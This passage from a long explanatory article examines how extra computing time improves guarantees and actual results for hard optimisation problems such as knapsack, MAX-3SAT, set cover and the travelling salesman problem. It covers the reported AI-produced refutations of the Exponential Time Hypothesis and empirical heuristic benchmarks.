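If the refutations of ETH by OpenAI and Anthropic are correct, this lower bound rests on a false assumption. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ryan Williams, a long-standing sceptic of ETH, and the two researchers who proposed it are helping to organize an independent review of the claims.

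Even a correct refutation may change little. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) accept the refutations but note that the new 3-SAT algorithms still take nearly exponential time. They propose relying on a weaker conjecture, that 3-SAT cannot be solved in 2^(n^(1−δ)) steps for any fixed δ above zero, and show that many lower bounds still hold with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. Bartlmae proves a bound of this kind for his network problem but leaves open how much of the bound for delivery routes can be recovered.

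Even a noticeably better scheme would make little difference to the firm. If the time were 2^((1/ε)^0.9) instead of 2^(1/ε), doubling the computing power at ε = 10 percent would reduce the error to 8.8 percent instead of 9.1. No such scheme is known, and Bartlmae expects that finding one would take highly nontrivial techniques.

### When the power of n depends on the error

Returns can be smaller still when the scheme is not efficient. One way to load the container is to try every set of k crates as a guess at the k most valuable crates in the best load. For each guess, the program sets aside any other crate worth more than the least valuable guessed one, then fills the remaining space in order of value per kilogram until a crate doesn't fit. When the guess is correct, adding just the part of that crate that fits would make the load worth at least as much as the best one, so the load falls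 short by less than the crate's value. That crate is worth no more than any of the k guessed crates, so its value is at most 1/k of the best load's.

Setting k = 1/ε gives the required accuracy. There are about n^k sets to try, so the time is roughly n^(1/ε). With 1,000 crates, 10⁹ steps allow k = 3 and an error of 33 percent, and 10¹² steps allow k = 4 and an error of 25 percent. A thousandfold increase in steps, or about ten doublings, therefore reduces the error by 8 percentage points. The gain from each doubling also shrinks as the instance grows, since a doubling adds 1/log₂(n) to k.

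Nobody needs this method for the ordinary knapsack problem, which has fully polynomial schemes. If the container has a volume limit as well as a weight limit, a version of the guessing method still works, but *Shifting is Optimal under Gap-ETH* (2026) cites a 2010 proof by Kulik and Shachnai that this problem has no efficient scheme. (The proof assumes a standard conjecture.)

The next table shows the gain from one doubling under each type of formula at ε = 10 percent, with all hidden constants set to 1. It includes the Euclidean TSP in three dimensions, for which Kisfaludi-Bak and colleagues give an exponent of order 1/ε².

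| Time | Example | ε after one doubling | Compute needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³/ε | knapsack, textbook scheme | 5.0% | 2 times |
| 1/ε² | knapsack, 2023 schemes with few crates | 7.1% | 4 times |
| 2^(1/ε) × n | routes in the plane | 9.1% | 1,024 times |
| n^(1/ε), n = 1,000 | guessing crates | 9.9% | 10³⁰ times |
| 2^(1/ε²) × n | routes in three dimensions | 9.95% | 2 × 10⁹⁰ times |

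### Hidden constants

The gain from doubling computing power depends on the constant in a formula's exponent, but not on a constant in front of the formula. The result for routes in the plane is 2^O(1/ε), which covers both 2^(1/ε) and 2^(10/ε). With 2^(10/ε), reaching an error of 10 percent takes about 10³⁰ steps per stop, and doubling the computing power from there lowers the error only to 9.9 percent. The 9.1 percent in the table therefore illustrates the formula's shape, and the firm can't use it as a forecast.

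The new 3-SAT algorithms are an extreme example. Brunner and colleagues give the algorithms' running time as 2^O(n log log n/√log n). *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of that type would gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. If we instead set the constant hidden by the O to 1 and use base-2 logarithms, the formula falls below the 2ⁿ of exhaustive search above just 65,536 variables, a size that fits easily on a laptop.

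### Guarantees and actual results

Even when every constant is known, ε only limits the worst-case error. Suppose the task is to choose the most valuable load for a container from 1,000 crates, priced in whole cents, with the most expensive worth 1,000 euros. At ε = 1 percent, the textbook scheme rounds prices down to multiples of 0.01 × 1,000/1,000 euros, or one cent. This changes no prices, so the scheme finds the best load exactly, although it guarantees only 99 percent of that load's value. Doubling the compute raises the guarantee to 99.5 percent but doesn't change which crates are chosen.

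The discrepancy can be much larger for routes. If the running time of 2^(1/ε) applied to the tour of Korean bars, guaranteeing the 0.09 percent gap that Helsgaun reached within an hour would take about 10³³⁵ steps. His result does not contradict the lower bound under Gap-ETH, because that bound also concerns only the worst instances.

The change in a guarantee also doesn't predict the change in the solution. Suppose the shortest route is 100 km, and doubling the computing lowers the guaranteed maximum from 110 km to 109.1 km. The actual route might shorten from 109 km to 101 km, or stay at 102 km. It might even lengthen from 102 km to 103 km, because a run with a smaller ε uses a different grid and may find a worse route. A firm can avoid that loss by keeping the better of its two routes, but it still can't tell from the formula how much distance the second night of computing will save.

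## Finding where approximation guarantees stop

Some problems have no approximation scheme. A fast method guarantees a certain quality on every instance, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee more unless P = NP. Extra compute then doesn't improve the best guarantee until there is enough for a nearly exhaustive search. On other hard problems, the guarantee improves gradually as compute increases from what the fast method needs to what a nearly exhaustive search needs, and it is again possible to calculate the gain from doubling the compute.

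### The seven-eighths threshold

MAX-3SAT is the standard example of a problem with a threshold. The input is a 3-SAT formula whose conditions each involve three different variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The aim is to satisfy as many conditions as possible.

Setting each variable by a coin flip satisfies 875 of 1,000 conditions on average, because a condition fails only if all three of its parts fail, which happens with probability 1/8. A program can guarantee at least that many by fixing the variables one at a time. For each variable, it calculates the average number of conditions satisfied if the variable is true and if it is false, with coin flips for the variables not yet fixed, and keeps the value with the higher average. The average never falls, so the final assignment satisfies at least 875.

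Johan Håstad proved that, for every constant ε above zero, it is NP-hard to satisfy 7/8 + ε of the optimal number of clauses, even in formulas that some assignment satisfies completely (cited in Manurangsi and Trevisan, 2018, *Mildly Exponential Time Approximation Algorithms for Vertex Cover, Uniform Sparsest Cut*). If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 87.5 percent of the optimum. A program that takes n² steps and one that takes n¹⁰ steps therefore face the same limit, although the second may use far more compute.

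### Proofs that a checker can sample

Håstad's theorem relies on *probabilistically checkable proofs* (PCPs). Suppose someone claims that a formula with 1,000 conditions is satisfiable and offers an assignment as proof. A checker who tests one condition at random reads only three values, but if the assignment violates just one condition, the checker misses the error 99.9 percent of the time. A PCP is a longer version of the proof, written so that a fixed fraction of the possible tests fail if the claim is false. The checker can then catch a false claim with a few random tests, however long the proof is.

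The first PCPs spread errors out by encoding the proof as the values of polynomials. For example, two numbers, a and b, can be encoded as the 101 values of a + bx for x from 0 to 100. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so changing either number changes at least 100 of the 101 values. A full PCP encodes an entire assignment with a more elaborate code and tests whether the values form a valid encoding.

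A PCP turns an exact problem into an approximate one. Each bit of the proof becomes a variable, and each test the checker might make becomes a condition on those variables. If the original formula is satisfiable, some proof passes every test, so some assignment satisfies all the conditions. If it is not, every proof fails at least, say, 1 percent of the tests. A program that always satisfied more than 99 percent as many conditions as the best possible assignment would reveal which case holds, and so solve the original NP-hard problem. Håstad widened the gap between the two cases with tests that read three bits. When the original formula is unsatisfiable, no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the resulting conditions.

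### From "not polynomial" to "almost exponential"

A PCP of any polynomial size is enough to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm. Its exact size matters for working out how much more time a better guarantee would take.

Suppose deciding a formula of size s takes 2^s steps and the PCP turns it into s³ conditions. A formula with a million conditions then comes from an original of size 100, so we can conclude only that approximating it takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. If the PCP produces only about s × log s conditions, the original has size at least 50,000 and the bound is at least 2^50,000. This is why theorists have worked to make PCPs nearly as short as ordinary proofs.

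In 2007, Irit Dinur published a PCP whose size is s times a power of log s, but a false claim may fail only a small fraction of its tests. Bafna, Minzer and Vyas (2024), in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, kept the size nearly linear and made the chance of accepting a false claim arbitrarily small. If ETH holds, their result implies that no algorithm guarantees a 7/8 + ε approximation for 3-SAT in 2^(n/log^C n) steps, where C is a constant that depends on ε.

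In their construction, the writer of the proof gives the values of whole groups of variables at once, and the checker tests whether overlapping groups agree. Even if a proof is wrong in only a few places, a large group is likely to include one of them. Using every group would make the proof far too long, so the construction takes a sparse selection of groups from a *high-dimensional expander*, a network that is very well connected despite having few links. According to *3-Query RLDCs are Strictly Stronger than 3-Query LDCs* (2025), the construction first adapts the original tests to this network by routing information between distant points so that a few corrupted points do little harm, and a final step shortens the answers that the checker reads.

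*Improved Multilayered PCPs and Hypergraph Vertex Cover* (Karthik C.S. and Minzer, 2026) presents another nearly linear construction, with proofs obtained from ChatGPT 5.6 Pro. The problem is to choose the fewest delegates such that every committee of k people includes at least one. An easy method takes any committee without a delegate, makes all its members delegates, and repeats. The committees taken don't overlap, and the best solution needs at least one delegate from each, so the method uses at most k times as many delegates as necessary. For committees of four or more, the paper proves that guaranteeing any factor below k is NP-hard. Assuming ETH, it also proves that guarantees require almost exponential time, but only for factors below k − 1, so it leaves open how much time a factor of 3.5 takes for committees of four.

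The bound of 2^(n/log^C n) is "almost exponential" only for very large instances. If C were 5, the bound for a million variables would be about 1.2 steps, which rules out no practical algorithm.

### If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

The OpenAI and Anthropic proofs threaten the assumption behind these bounds. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that a check in the proof language Lean confirms a slightly weaker running time than OpenAI's paper claims, but one that would still refute ETH. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the researchers leading the independent review warned against treating their participation as certification.

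Specialists have disagreed about the damage. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that the computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov said around 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination. Brunner and colleagues expect little to change if theorists replace ETH with the weaker conjecture that 3-SAT takes nearly exponential time. This weaker conjecture is equivalent to one that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Combined with Dinur's PCP, it implies that, beyond some fixed ratio, approximating MAX-3SAT with m conditions takes more than 2^(m^(1−δ)) steps for any fixed δ above zero. The δ absorbs the extra logarithmic factors in the PCP's size. Brunner and colleagues' argument covers any PCP of nearly linear size, so it should preserve the 7/8 threshold of Bafna and colleagues in the same form.

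The new algorithms do not contradict the original bound for 7/8 + ε if C is larger than 1/2, because they take 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, which is more than 2^(n/log^C n) on large formulas. The refutation would leave that bound without a proof but would not show that it is false.

*Mind the Gap?* (2025) cites a reduction from 3-SAT to a gap problem whose size is linear in that of the formula, with no logarithmic factor. The gap problem is a list of equations that each fix whether a sum of variables is odd or even. Some assignment satisfies 5/8 of the equations if the formula is satisfiable, and every assignment satisfies at most a slightly smaller fraction if it is not. Under ETH, this gives a fully exponential bound, but the difference between that and an almost exponential bound would disappear under the weaker conjecture.

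*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* notes that the Anthropic algorithm can also count how many assignments satisfy exactly j conditions, for every j, and so solve MAX-3SAT exactly in 2^O(m/√log m) steps. On formulas with as many conditions as variables, the paper's improved version becomes faster than the best known methods only beyond about 2¹⁰¹⁶ conditions. For any formula a computer could store, getting past the approximation threshold therefore still takes as much computation as before.

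### Buying quality with exponential time

The known way to improve the guarantee for MAX-3SAT beyond 7/8 is *limited brute force*. Manurangsi and Trevisan describe a method that picks some of the n variables, tries every combination of values for them, and sets the rest at random. Guaranteeing 7/8 + ε requires picking a number of variables proportional to εn, which takes 2^O(εn) steps. Doubling the compute lets the method pick one more variable, which raises the guarantee by 0.1 percentage points if there are 1,000 variables and the constant of proportionality is 1.

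Independent set allows the same kind of improvement, with no threshold at any constant ratio. In the earlier example, a chain wants shops in as many districts as possible, with no two in neighbouring districts. Suppose there are 200 districts and "neighbouring" can mean any conflict between two of them, so Baker's scheme for flat maps doesn't apply. The chain splits the districts into five groups of 40 and checks all 2⁴⁰ subsets of each group. At least one group contains a fifth or more of the shops in the best overall solution, so the largest solution found in a single group is at least a fifth as large as the overall optimum. With r groups of n/r districts, the method guarantees 1/r of the optimum in about 2^(n/r) steps per group.

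If compute doubles, the chain can handle groups of 41, but it still needs five groups to cover 200 districts. It can benefit by arranging the districts in a circle and solving every run of 41 consecutive ones. Each district lies in 41 of the 200 runs, so an average run contains 41/200 of the best solution, and some run contains at least that much. This lowers the factor r from 5 to 4.88 and raises the guaranteed share of the optimum from 20 to 20.5 percent. Each further doubling adds another half a percentage point. Reaching 40 percent takes 2⁸⁰ steps per run, or about a trillion times the original compute.

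A faster way of solving each run helps far more. *Exponential-Time Approximation of Hard Problems* (Cygan, Kowalik and colleagues, 2008) cites an exact algorithm that takes about 2^(n/3.47) steps. With 2⁴⁰ steps per run, this algorithm can solve runs of about 139 districts and guarantee about 69 percent of the optimum. If the chain checked subsets one by one, it would need 99 doublings of computing power to reach the same guarantee.

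Bansal and colleagues found a way to approximate faster than by solving groups. Their algorithm picks a district with many neighbours. Opening a shop there excludes all the neighbours, so an exact search would explore both the case with the shop and the case without it. The new algorithm explores the case with the shop with a probability of only 1/r. This eliminates most of the branching, and the solution still averages at least 1/r of the optimum. Once no district has many neighbours, a known method for sparse conflicts handles the rest. On large enough graphs, this divides the exponent n/r by roughly log² r. However, at r = 32, with the hidden constants set to 1, the new algorithm is faster only above about 27,000 districts, where both methods take about 2⁸³³ steps.

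### Covering problems

Suppose a city has n neighbourhoods and a list of possible fire stations, each able to reach some of the neighbourhoods. The *set cover* problem is to reach every neighbourhood with the fewest stations. Cygan and colleagues convert any exact algorithm that takes c^n steps into one that takes about c^(n/r) steps and uses at most 1 + ln r times the minimum number of stations.

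If the best plan uses k stations, those stations together reach every neighbourhood still without cover, so at least one of them reaches 1/k or more of those neighbourhoods. If the city repeatedly picks the station that reaches the most uncovered neighbourhoods, each pick leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of them uncovered. After about k × ln r picks, at most n/r neighbourhoods remain. The exact algorithm covers these with at most k more stations, so the total is about k × (1 + ln r), which gives the ratio of 1 + ln r.

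With 200 neighbourhoods and an exact algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps, 2⁴⁰ steps give r = 5 and a ratio of 2.61. Doubling the steps to 2⁴¹ lowers the ratio to 2.58, an improvement of ln(41/40), or about 0.025, whatever the size of the city. For a million neighbourhoods, the same doubling lowers the ratio from 11.13 to 11.10.

*On subexponential running times for approximating directed Steiner tree and related problems* (Cygan, Kortsarz and Laekhanukit, 2018) proves that this trade-off is nearly the best possible. For α between 0 and 1, reaching a ratio of (1 − α) × ln n takes essentially 2^(n^α) steps, which matches the known algorithm up to a constant in the exponent. The proof assumes ETH and the Projection Games Conjecture, which states that PCPs of a particular compact form exist.

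*Time-Approximation Trade-offs for Inapproximable Problems* (Bonnet, Lampis and Paschos, 2015) establishes similar limits for other problems. One is to place as few shops as possible across n districts so that no two shops are in neighbouring districts and every district has a shop in it or next door. Trying all sets of up to n/r districts gives a ratio of r. If none of them works, every valid solution has more than n/r shops and at most n, so any valid solution is within a factor of r of the best. To show that little improvement is possible, the paper uses a PCP to build instances in which each failed test forces roughly r extra shops. A small fractional difference in the number of passed tests then becomes a difference of a factor of about r in the number of shops.

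The next table compares known running times with the limits that these papers derive from ETH, where δ is any fixed number above zero.

| Problem | Guarantee | Known running time | Not achievable under ETH |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX-3SAT | 7/8 + ε | 2^O(εn) | 2^(n/log^C n) |
| Independent set | 1/r of the optimum | 2^(n/r) | 2^(n^(1−δ)/r^(1+δ)) |
| Fewest shops, none adjacent | r times the optimum | about r^(n/r) | 2^(n^(1−δ)/r^(1+δ)) |
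| Set cover | (1 − α) ln n times the optimum | 2^O(n^α) | nearly 2^(n^α), also assuming the Projection Games Conjecture |

The limit for independent set applies to r up to about √n and assumes a version of ETH that covers randomized algorithms. If ETH were refuted, the limit for fixed r would no longer be supported. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the claimed algorithms would also solve independent set exactly in subexponential time. On large enough instances, solving the problem exactly would then be faster than approximating it in 2^(n/5) steps. The paper reports no known consequence of this kind for several problems in which the chosen points must form a connected network.

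### A trade-off that needs no conjecture

Restricting what the program may do removes the need for unproven assumptions. *Optimally Repurposing Existing Algorithms to Obtain Exponential-Time Approximations* (Esmer, Kulik and colleagues, 2023) considers problems that ask for the smallest valid subset of n elements, where adding elements to a valid set keeps it valid. It gives the best possible running time for every approximation ratio when the program can learn about the instance only by testing whether a given subset is valid.

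With 100 elements, finding the exact optimum takes about 2¹⁰⁰ tests. Getting within 10 percent of it takes 2⁷⁸, within 50 percent takes 2⁴⁷, and within a factor of two takes 2³². Here the guarantee improves smoothly but slowly. Doubling the number of tests from 2⁴⁷ to 2⁴⁸ lowers the maximum excess over the optimum from 50 percent to 47.8 percent.

Knowledge of the problem can help much more than doubling the computing power. Suppose a host with 100 guests wants to uninvite as few as possible so that the rest can sit at two tables with no quarrelling pair at the same table. A known algorithm solves this exactly, and quickly if few guests have to go. Esmer and colleagues use it to get within 10 percent of the minimum in about 2⁴⁵ steps instead of 2⁷⁸, which is equivalent to doubling the computing power more than 30 times. They also prove that if a program can only run this algorithm and test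 solutions, no other way of using the algorithm is significantly faster.

### Unique Games: a slope instead of a cliff

The threshold for polynomial time may not be as steep for every problem as it is for MAX-3SAT. In a *Unique Games* instance, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. For example, the variables might be clocks, and one constraint might be "clock B is three hours ahead of clock A". If all the constraints are consistent, the problem is easy to solve by setting one clock in each group of linked clocks and working out the others from it.

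A few false statements make the problem hard, because one mistake early in the chain can make every later clock wrong. Subhash Khot's *Unique Games Conjecture* of 2002 states that, if the number of possible values is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances in which some setting satisfies 99 percent of the constraints from those in which no setting satisfies even 1 percent. The conjecture makes the same claim for any other pair of percentages, as long as the higher is below 100 and the lower is above 0. If it is true, many known approximation ratios are optimal, including the factor of two for *vertex cover*, the problem with committees of two people.

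Manurangsi and Trevisan describe an algorithm by Arora, Barak and Steurer that satisfies a small share of the constraints in Unique Games without the almost exponential time this would take if the problem behaved like MAX-3SAT. If some setting satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints, the algorithm satisfies a fraction ε in 2^(n^poly(ε)) steps, where n is the number of variables and the exponent poly(ε) shrinks with ε. If that exponent were 1/3, an instance with a million variables would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, whereas limited brute force at ε = 1 percent would take about 2^10,000.

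The algorithm restricts how the conjecture could be proved, though it does not refute it. Suppose a proof converts 3-SAT formulas of size s into Unique Games instances of size s^b. The algorithm could then decide 3-SAT in about 2^(s^(b × poly(ε))) steps. If b were small, this would contradict even the weaker conjecture that 3-SAT takes nearly exponential time. Under that conjecture, the instances must be much larger than the formulas, with b growing as ε shrinks. Even if polynomial-time algorithms cannot pass an approximation threshold, slower algorithms that are still far faster than exhaustive search may pass it.

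It is less clear whether this slope extends to vertex cover, which is at least as hard as Unique Games and possibly harder. Manurangsi and Trevisan give an algorithm with a ratio of 2 − 1/O(r) in about 2^(n/2^(r²)) steps. Ignoring constants, r = 3 gives an exponent of n/512, compared with n/3 for limited brute force. They note that no conjecture they discuss rules out a ratio of 1.2 in 2^O(√n) steps.

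### Barriers on random instances

All the lower bounds so far concern worst-case instances. Random instances are a separate test because nobody designed them to be hard, and they can be much easier.

Suppose a host seats n guests at two tables, and each pair of guests has a random score drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A pair's score is added to the total if they share a table and subtracted if they don't. Maximizing the total is equivalent to finding the lowest-energy state of the *Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass*, a physics model of a disordered magnet.

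A random seating has an average total of zero. If guests arrive one at a time and each takes the table with the better total so far, the i-th guest adds about 0.8 × √i on average, which sums to about 0.53 × n^1.5 for n guests. The optimum for large n is about 0.763 × n^1.5, so with 10,000 guests this method reaches about 532,000 of a possible 763,000, or 70 percent.

In 2019, Andrea Montanari published an algorithm that closes the rest of the gap. For any fixed ε > 0, it reaches a fraction 1 − ε of the optimum on almost every large random instance, in time proportional to n². His proof relies on an unproven but widely believed property of the model. The algorithm starts with every guest halfway between the tables and moves all the guests in many small steps, using the scores and the positions so far to choose each step. Under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time method guarantees any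 fixed fraction of the optimum for arbitrary scores, but this worst-case limit does not apply to typical instances.

Other random problems do seem to have barriers. One is finding the largest set of points with no links between them in a random network of about a million points (2²⁰), where each pair is linked with probability 1/2. A simple method is to keep picking any point not linked to those already picked. Each pick rules out about half of the remaining points, so the method stops after about 20 picks. Calculating the expected number of sets of each size shows that the largest almost certainly has about 33 points. In 1976, Richard Karp asked whether a polynomial-time method could beat the simple one by a constant factor, and decades of work did not produce one. Listing all the sets without links would find the largest, but there are about 10⁴⁷ of them.

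David Gamarnik and others explain such barriers by the *overlap gap property*. In a problem with this property, any two near-optimal solutions share either most of their points or few of them, never an intermediate number. A method is stable if a small change to the instance changes its answer only slightly. Suppose we run a stable method on one random network, then change the links a few at a time until the network is completely new. The overlap between the first answer and the current one starts at 100 percent and ends low. Because the answer changes only slightly at each step, the overlap must pass through the intermediate range. If the gap also holds between solutions to the different networks along the way, the method cannot have produced near-optimal answers throughout.

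Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan used this argument in 2014 to show that methods in which each point decides from its immediate surroundings cannot find sets close to the largest size in sparse random networks. Later work lowered the barrier to about half the largest set's size, roughly what simple methods reach. Researchers expect no such gap in the seating problem, and Montanari's proof assumes there is none. The gap does appear if scores belong to groups of four guests instead of pairs.

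The argument doesn't apply to unstable methods, such as the elimination method taught in school algebra, where changing one equation can change the whole solution. Random systems of equations that specify whether sums of variables are odd or even can have an overlap gap, yet elimination solves them quickly. An overlap gap is therefore good evidence that local search and similar methods will fail, but it doesn't prove that a problem is hard.

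### Human and machine solvers

Håstad's threshold applies to any procedure that a computer could simulate with a polynomial slowdown. If human reasoning is such a procedure, then no person, team of experts or AI with a data centre can guarantee 88 percent of the optimum on every large MAX-3SAT formula in polynomial time unless P = NP.

But we can't infer much from this shared limit about a contest on one formula. If all 1,000 conditions can be satisfied at once, a person might find an assignment that satisfies 900 while a machine finds one that satisfies all of them, and neither result would contradict a theorem about guarantees. Predicting the machine's lead requires measurements on similar formulas.

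## Measuring the curve on real instances

The delivery firm can measure how much a second night of computing shortens its routes by running its program on old lists of stops and recording the length of the best route found each time the computing time doubles. The result describes the firm's own program and kind of stops, unlike the guarantees in the last two sections.

### Setting up the measurement

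The firm first chooses a fixed set of instances that resemble tomorrow's list, because the type of instance can matter more than the program. Johnson and McGeoch (1997), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, tested route-finding programs on two kinds of artificial instance, one where the cities are random points in a square and one where every distance is a random number unrelated to any map. With about 32,000 cities, a method called 3-opt found routes 2.9 percent longer than a lower bound on the shortest possible length for the first kind, and 80 percent longer for the second.

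Next, the firm computes a lower bound for each instance. Johnson and McGeoch use the *Held-Karp bound*, the minimum of the linear program with only the two kinds of rule from the two-town example. On random points, the shortest tour is about 0.7 percent longer than this bound.

The firm then runs its program with different time budgets, for example one, two and four hours, and records the best route at each. For many programs, the log of one long run gives all these results, but some programs adjust their search to the time limit. *Simulated annealing*, for example, at first accepts many changes that lengthen the route and later accepts fewer, on a schedule the user sets. A run stopped halfway is still accepting such changes, so each budget needs a separate run. On 1,000 random cities, Johnson and McGeoch's annealing program ended 2.02 percent above the bound after 228 seconds. With a schedule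 four times as slow, it ended 1.66 percent above the bound after 805 seconds.

Most of these programs make random choices that depend on a starting number called a *seed*, so the firm should repeat every run with several seeds and plot the average gap. If it plots the best of ten runs instead, it has to count the compute of all ten. Johnson and McGeoch averaged ten runs per instance on instances of up to 10,000 cities, and they suggest that even with this averaging, only differences of at least 0.1 percentage points may be meaningful.

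All the runs should use the same machine. For a challenge on the travelling salesman problem, the research centre DIMACS timed one benchmark program on each participating group's computer and used the result to convert running times to make them comparable. Its *Results Page* (2002) warns that the converted times may be wrong by as much as a factor of two.

Finally, separate code should recalculate the length of every route from the original data. Johnson and McGeoch mention impressive published results that came from a corrupted copy of an instance. Hossain and Fahim (2026), in *QAOA Inside ADMM*, report that their first program halved some terms of the objective it was supposed to minimize. On 66 of 80 test instances, the solution that minimized the faulty objective was not the true optimum.

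### How local search shortens a tour

*Local search* starts from a complete tour and repeatedly makes a small change that shortens it. It stops when no single change of the permitted type would shorten the tour.

A *2-opt* move removes two links from a tour and joins the two resulting paths the other way. Suppose four stops lie at the corners of a 4 km by 3 km rectangle, and the tour uses both diagonals and both short sides. Its length is 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 16 km. Replacing the diagonals with the two long sides shortens it to 14 km. A *3-opt* move can replace three links at once, for example to move a group of neighbouring stops to another part of the tour.

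With 100,000 cities there are about five billion possible 2-opt moves, far too many to check after every change. But if a move shortens the tour, at least one new link must be shorter than a removed link that shares a city with it, so the program can start at a city and consider only new links shorter than the one it would remove there. Johnson and McGeoch's programs also limit the search to each city's 20 nearest neighbours, which makes them far faster and the final tour only slightly worse.

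The *Lin-Kernighan* method, published in 1973, replaces a variable number of links by making a chain of 2-opt moves, each starting where the previous one ended. Unlike simple local search, it can pass through a longer tour to reach a shorter one. The chain can continue as long as the added links, excluding the one that closes the tour, are shorter in total than the removed ones. The program then keeps the best tour found along the way. A chain must eventually end because it may not remove a link it has added. On random points, chains average only about three moves beyond the initial exchange.

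### Heuristics against a method with a guarantee

The next table gives Johnson and McGeoch's results for 100,000 random cities, with running times on a 150 MHz processor of the 1990s.

| Method | Excess over the Held-Karp bound | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 23.6% | 6 |
| Greedy | 14.9% | 23 |
| 2-opt | 4.9% | 59 |
| 3-opt | 3.0% | 69 |
| Lin-Kernighan | 2.0% | 150 |
| Christofides | 9.9% | 23,009 |

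The nearest-neighbour method always goes to the closest city it has not visited. The greedy method repeatedly adds the shortest link that would not give a city three links or close a loop early. The three local search methods start from a greedy tour. Of the 59 seconds 2-opt took, 41 went on listing each city's neighbours, 12 on building the starting tour, and only 6 on the 2-opt moves themselves.

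Christofides' method is the only one in the table that guarantees a tour within a fixed factor of the optimum, the 3/2 from the first section. It first connects all the cities with the shortest possible network. This network is no longer than the best tour, because removing one link from that tour would also leave all the cities connected. The method then pairs up the cities with an odd number of links and links each pair, which adds at most half the length of the best tour. Every city now has an even number of links, so a driver can travel along each link once and return to the start. Skipping repeated visits turns this trip into a tour.

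Finding the shortest pairing is slow, and the whole method took more than six hours. Its tour was nearly 7 percent longer than the one 3-opt found in 69 seconds. Johnson and McGeoch estimate that the excess would have been about 15 percent without a careful choice of which visits to skip.

Applying 2-opt to Christofides' tour can improve it without losing the guarantee, since 2-opt never makes a tour longer. However, a better starting tour does not always lead to a better result. On 1,000 random cities, 2-opt brought tours from the Clarke-Wright savings method from 11.4 percent above the bound to 8.5 percent, and greedy tours from 17.6 percent to 4.9 percent. Johnson and McGeoch suggest that local search depends on having defects to fix, and that a very good starting tour may have too few. The firm should therefore keep the starting method fixed when measuring the effect of compute.

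Each row of the table is a different method, so the table does not form a quality-compute curve. Switching from 2-opt to 3-opt reduces the excess by 1.9 points and takes 17 percent more time, but the gain comes from a better type of move. To isolate the effect of compute, the firm needs to run one method at several compute budgets.

### One method at growing budgets

A single Lin-Kernighan run stops on its own, so it cannot use extra time. *Iterated Lin-Kernighan* continues by cutting the finished tour into four pieces and rejoining them in the order 2, 1, 4, 3, a change that Lin-Kernighan cannot normally find or directly undo. The program then improves the tour again, starting from the eight cities at the cuts, and returns to the previous tour if the result is longer. This method uses time far better on large instances than starting from scratch.

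Johnson and McGeoch ran the program for different numbers of iterations. The table shows their averages for 10,000 random cities. The last two columns are calculated from these averages, assuming that the optimum is 0.7 percent above the bound.

| Iterations | Seconds | Excess over the bound | Estimated gap from the optimum | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Lin-Kernighan run | 10 | 1.96% | 1.26% | – |
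| 1,000 | 189 | 1.26% | 0.56% | 0.17 points |
| 3,162 | 524 | 1.04% | 0.34% | 0.15 points |
| 10,000 | 1,570 | 0.89% | 0.19% | 0.09 points |

Each doubling of the computing budget shortens a 100 km route by 90 to 170 metres. The low end of that range is about the smallest difference that Johnson and McGeoch consider meaningful, so it is safer to average the gain over several doublings than to compare two neighbouring budgets.

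The exponent is much less certain than the distance saved, because it depends on where the optimum lies. The saving between the last two rows is 0.15 points in every case, and the estimated gap falls roughly like compute^(−0.53). Johnson and McGeoch put the optimum between 0.6 and 0.8 percent above the bound, which gives an exponent of 0.38 at the low end and 0.89 at the high end. If the firm mistook the bound for the optimum, it would get 0.14.

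The number of iterations per city predicts quality well. With one iteration for every ten cities, the excess stays between 1.21 and 1.31 percent from 1,000 to 100,000 cities, while the time rises from 5 seconds to nearly three hours. If the firm's instances behave similarly, it can measure the curve quickly on small lists and apply it to larger ones at the same number of iterations per city.

### Programs whose curves cross

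The program with the best solution after an hour may not have the best one after a night. *Cascaded Large-Scale TSP Solving with Unified Neural Guidance* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two leading approaches to instances with more than 10,000 stops. Helsgaun's LKH, a powerful version of Lin-Kernighan, quickly reaches good tours but tends to get stuck. The *edge assembly crossover* method (EAX) improves more slowly but can end with better tours.

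EAX keeps many tours at once and combines them in pairs. To combine tours A and B, it finds a closed loop whose links come alternately from A and B, then removes the loop's A links from tour A and adds its B links. Every city still has two links, but the result may be several separate loops, which the program then joins. A tour can therefore gain a good arrangement from another tour even if no short series of local moves would reach it.

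Lv and colleagues' own program runs an LKH-style search first and then adds its best tour to a population for EAX. The best time to switch depends on the size of the instance. To find it, they compare the area under the whole gap curve for different switching times, because either method could have the smaller gap at a single moment. A firm that has one night for planning needs only the gap after one night and, if it is considering a computer twice as fast, the gap after two.

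### Finding the shortest tour and proving it

Helsgaun found the optimal tour of Korean bars a day after receiving the data, months before the team proved it optimal. According to the University of Waterloo, he had found tours of the same length in three independent runs by the fourth day. Such agreement is a good reason to stop searching, but it doesn't prove that the tour is optimal, because all the runs might miss the same better tour.

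Finding an optimal tour and proving that it is optimal have different curves, because a search can skip almost all tours and succeed as soon as it reaches an optimal one, while a proof has to rule out every shorter tour. As compute grows, the best tour found gets shorter and the lower bound rises, and either change narrows the gap between them.

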